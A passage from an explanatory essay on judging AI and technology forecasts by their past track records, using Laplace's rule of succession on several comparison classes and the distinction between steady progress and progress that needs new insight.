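Longer-range forecasts of technology have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel grade the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributes the higher rate in those fields to steady, long-running improvements in the technologies.

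Even forecasts made only one year ahead often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own and judged 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

Someone who wants to use such records to judge a forecast for 2030 must first choose a comparison class, the set of past forecasts that it most resembles. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then turns a record into a probability. If $s$ of $n$ past forecasts came true, the chance that the next one will is

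$$p = \frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

| Comparison class | Record | Chance for the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's failed forecasts of human-level AI | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| The loudest public AI predictions | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| The State of AI Report's year-ahead forecasts | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications | About 80% | About 80% |

The answers range from 6% to about 80% before taking into account any facts about AI in 2026. The calculation treats all forecasts in a class as equally hard, although predicting next year's best chatbot is much easier than predicting superintelligence.

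The first row has another problem. Until something happens for the first time, every forecast that it would have happened by now is wrong, even if it is about to happen. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how hard it is to predict an insight, and said its age hinted that it probably would not be solved soon. They were right in 2012, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer in October 2026, a month before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis.

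Their paper also offers a better way to choose a class. It separates progress that needs only steady work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs new insights, which they can't. A forecast of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2028 is mostly about the first kind. Superintelligence by 2030 belongs there only if Patel is right that AI can find any missing ideas through a large amount of routine research. If Karpathy and LeCun are right that it needs deeper new ideas, the record of steady trends is much weaker evidence about the date. Completed science is harder to classify, since it also depends on discoveries that nobody can yet describe.
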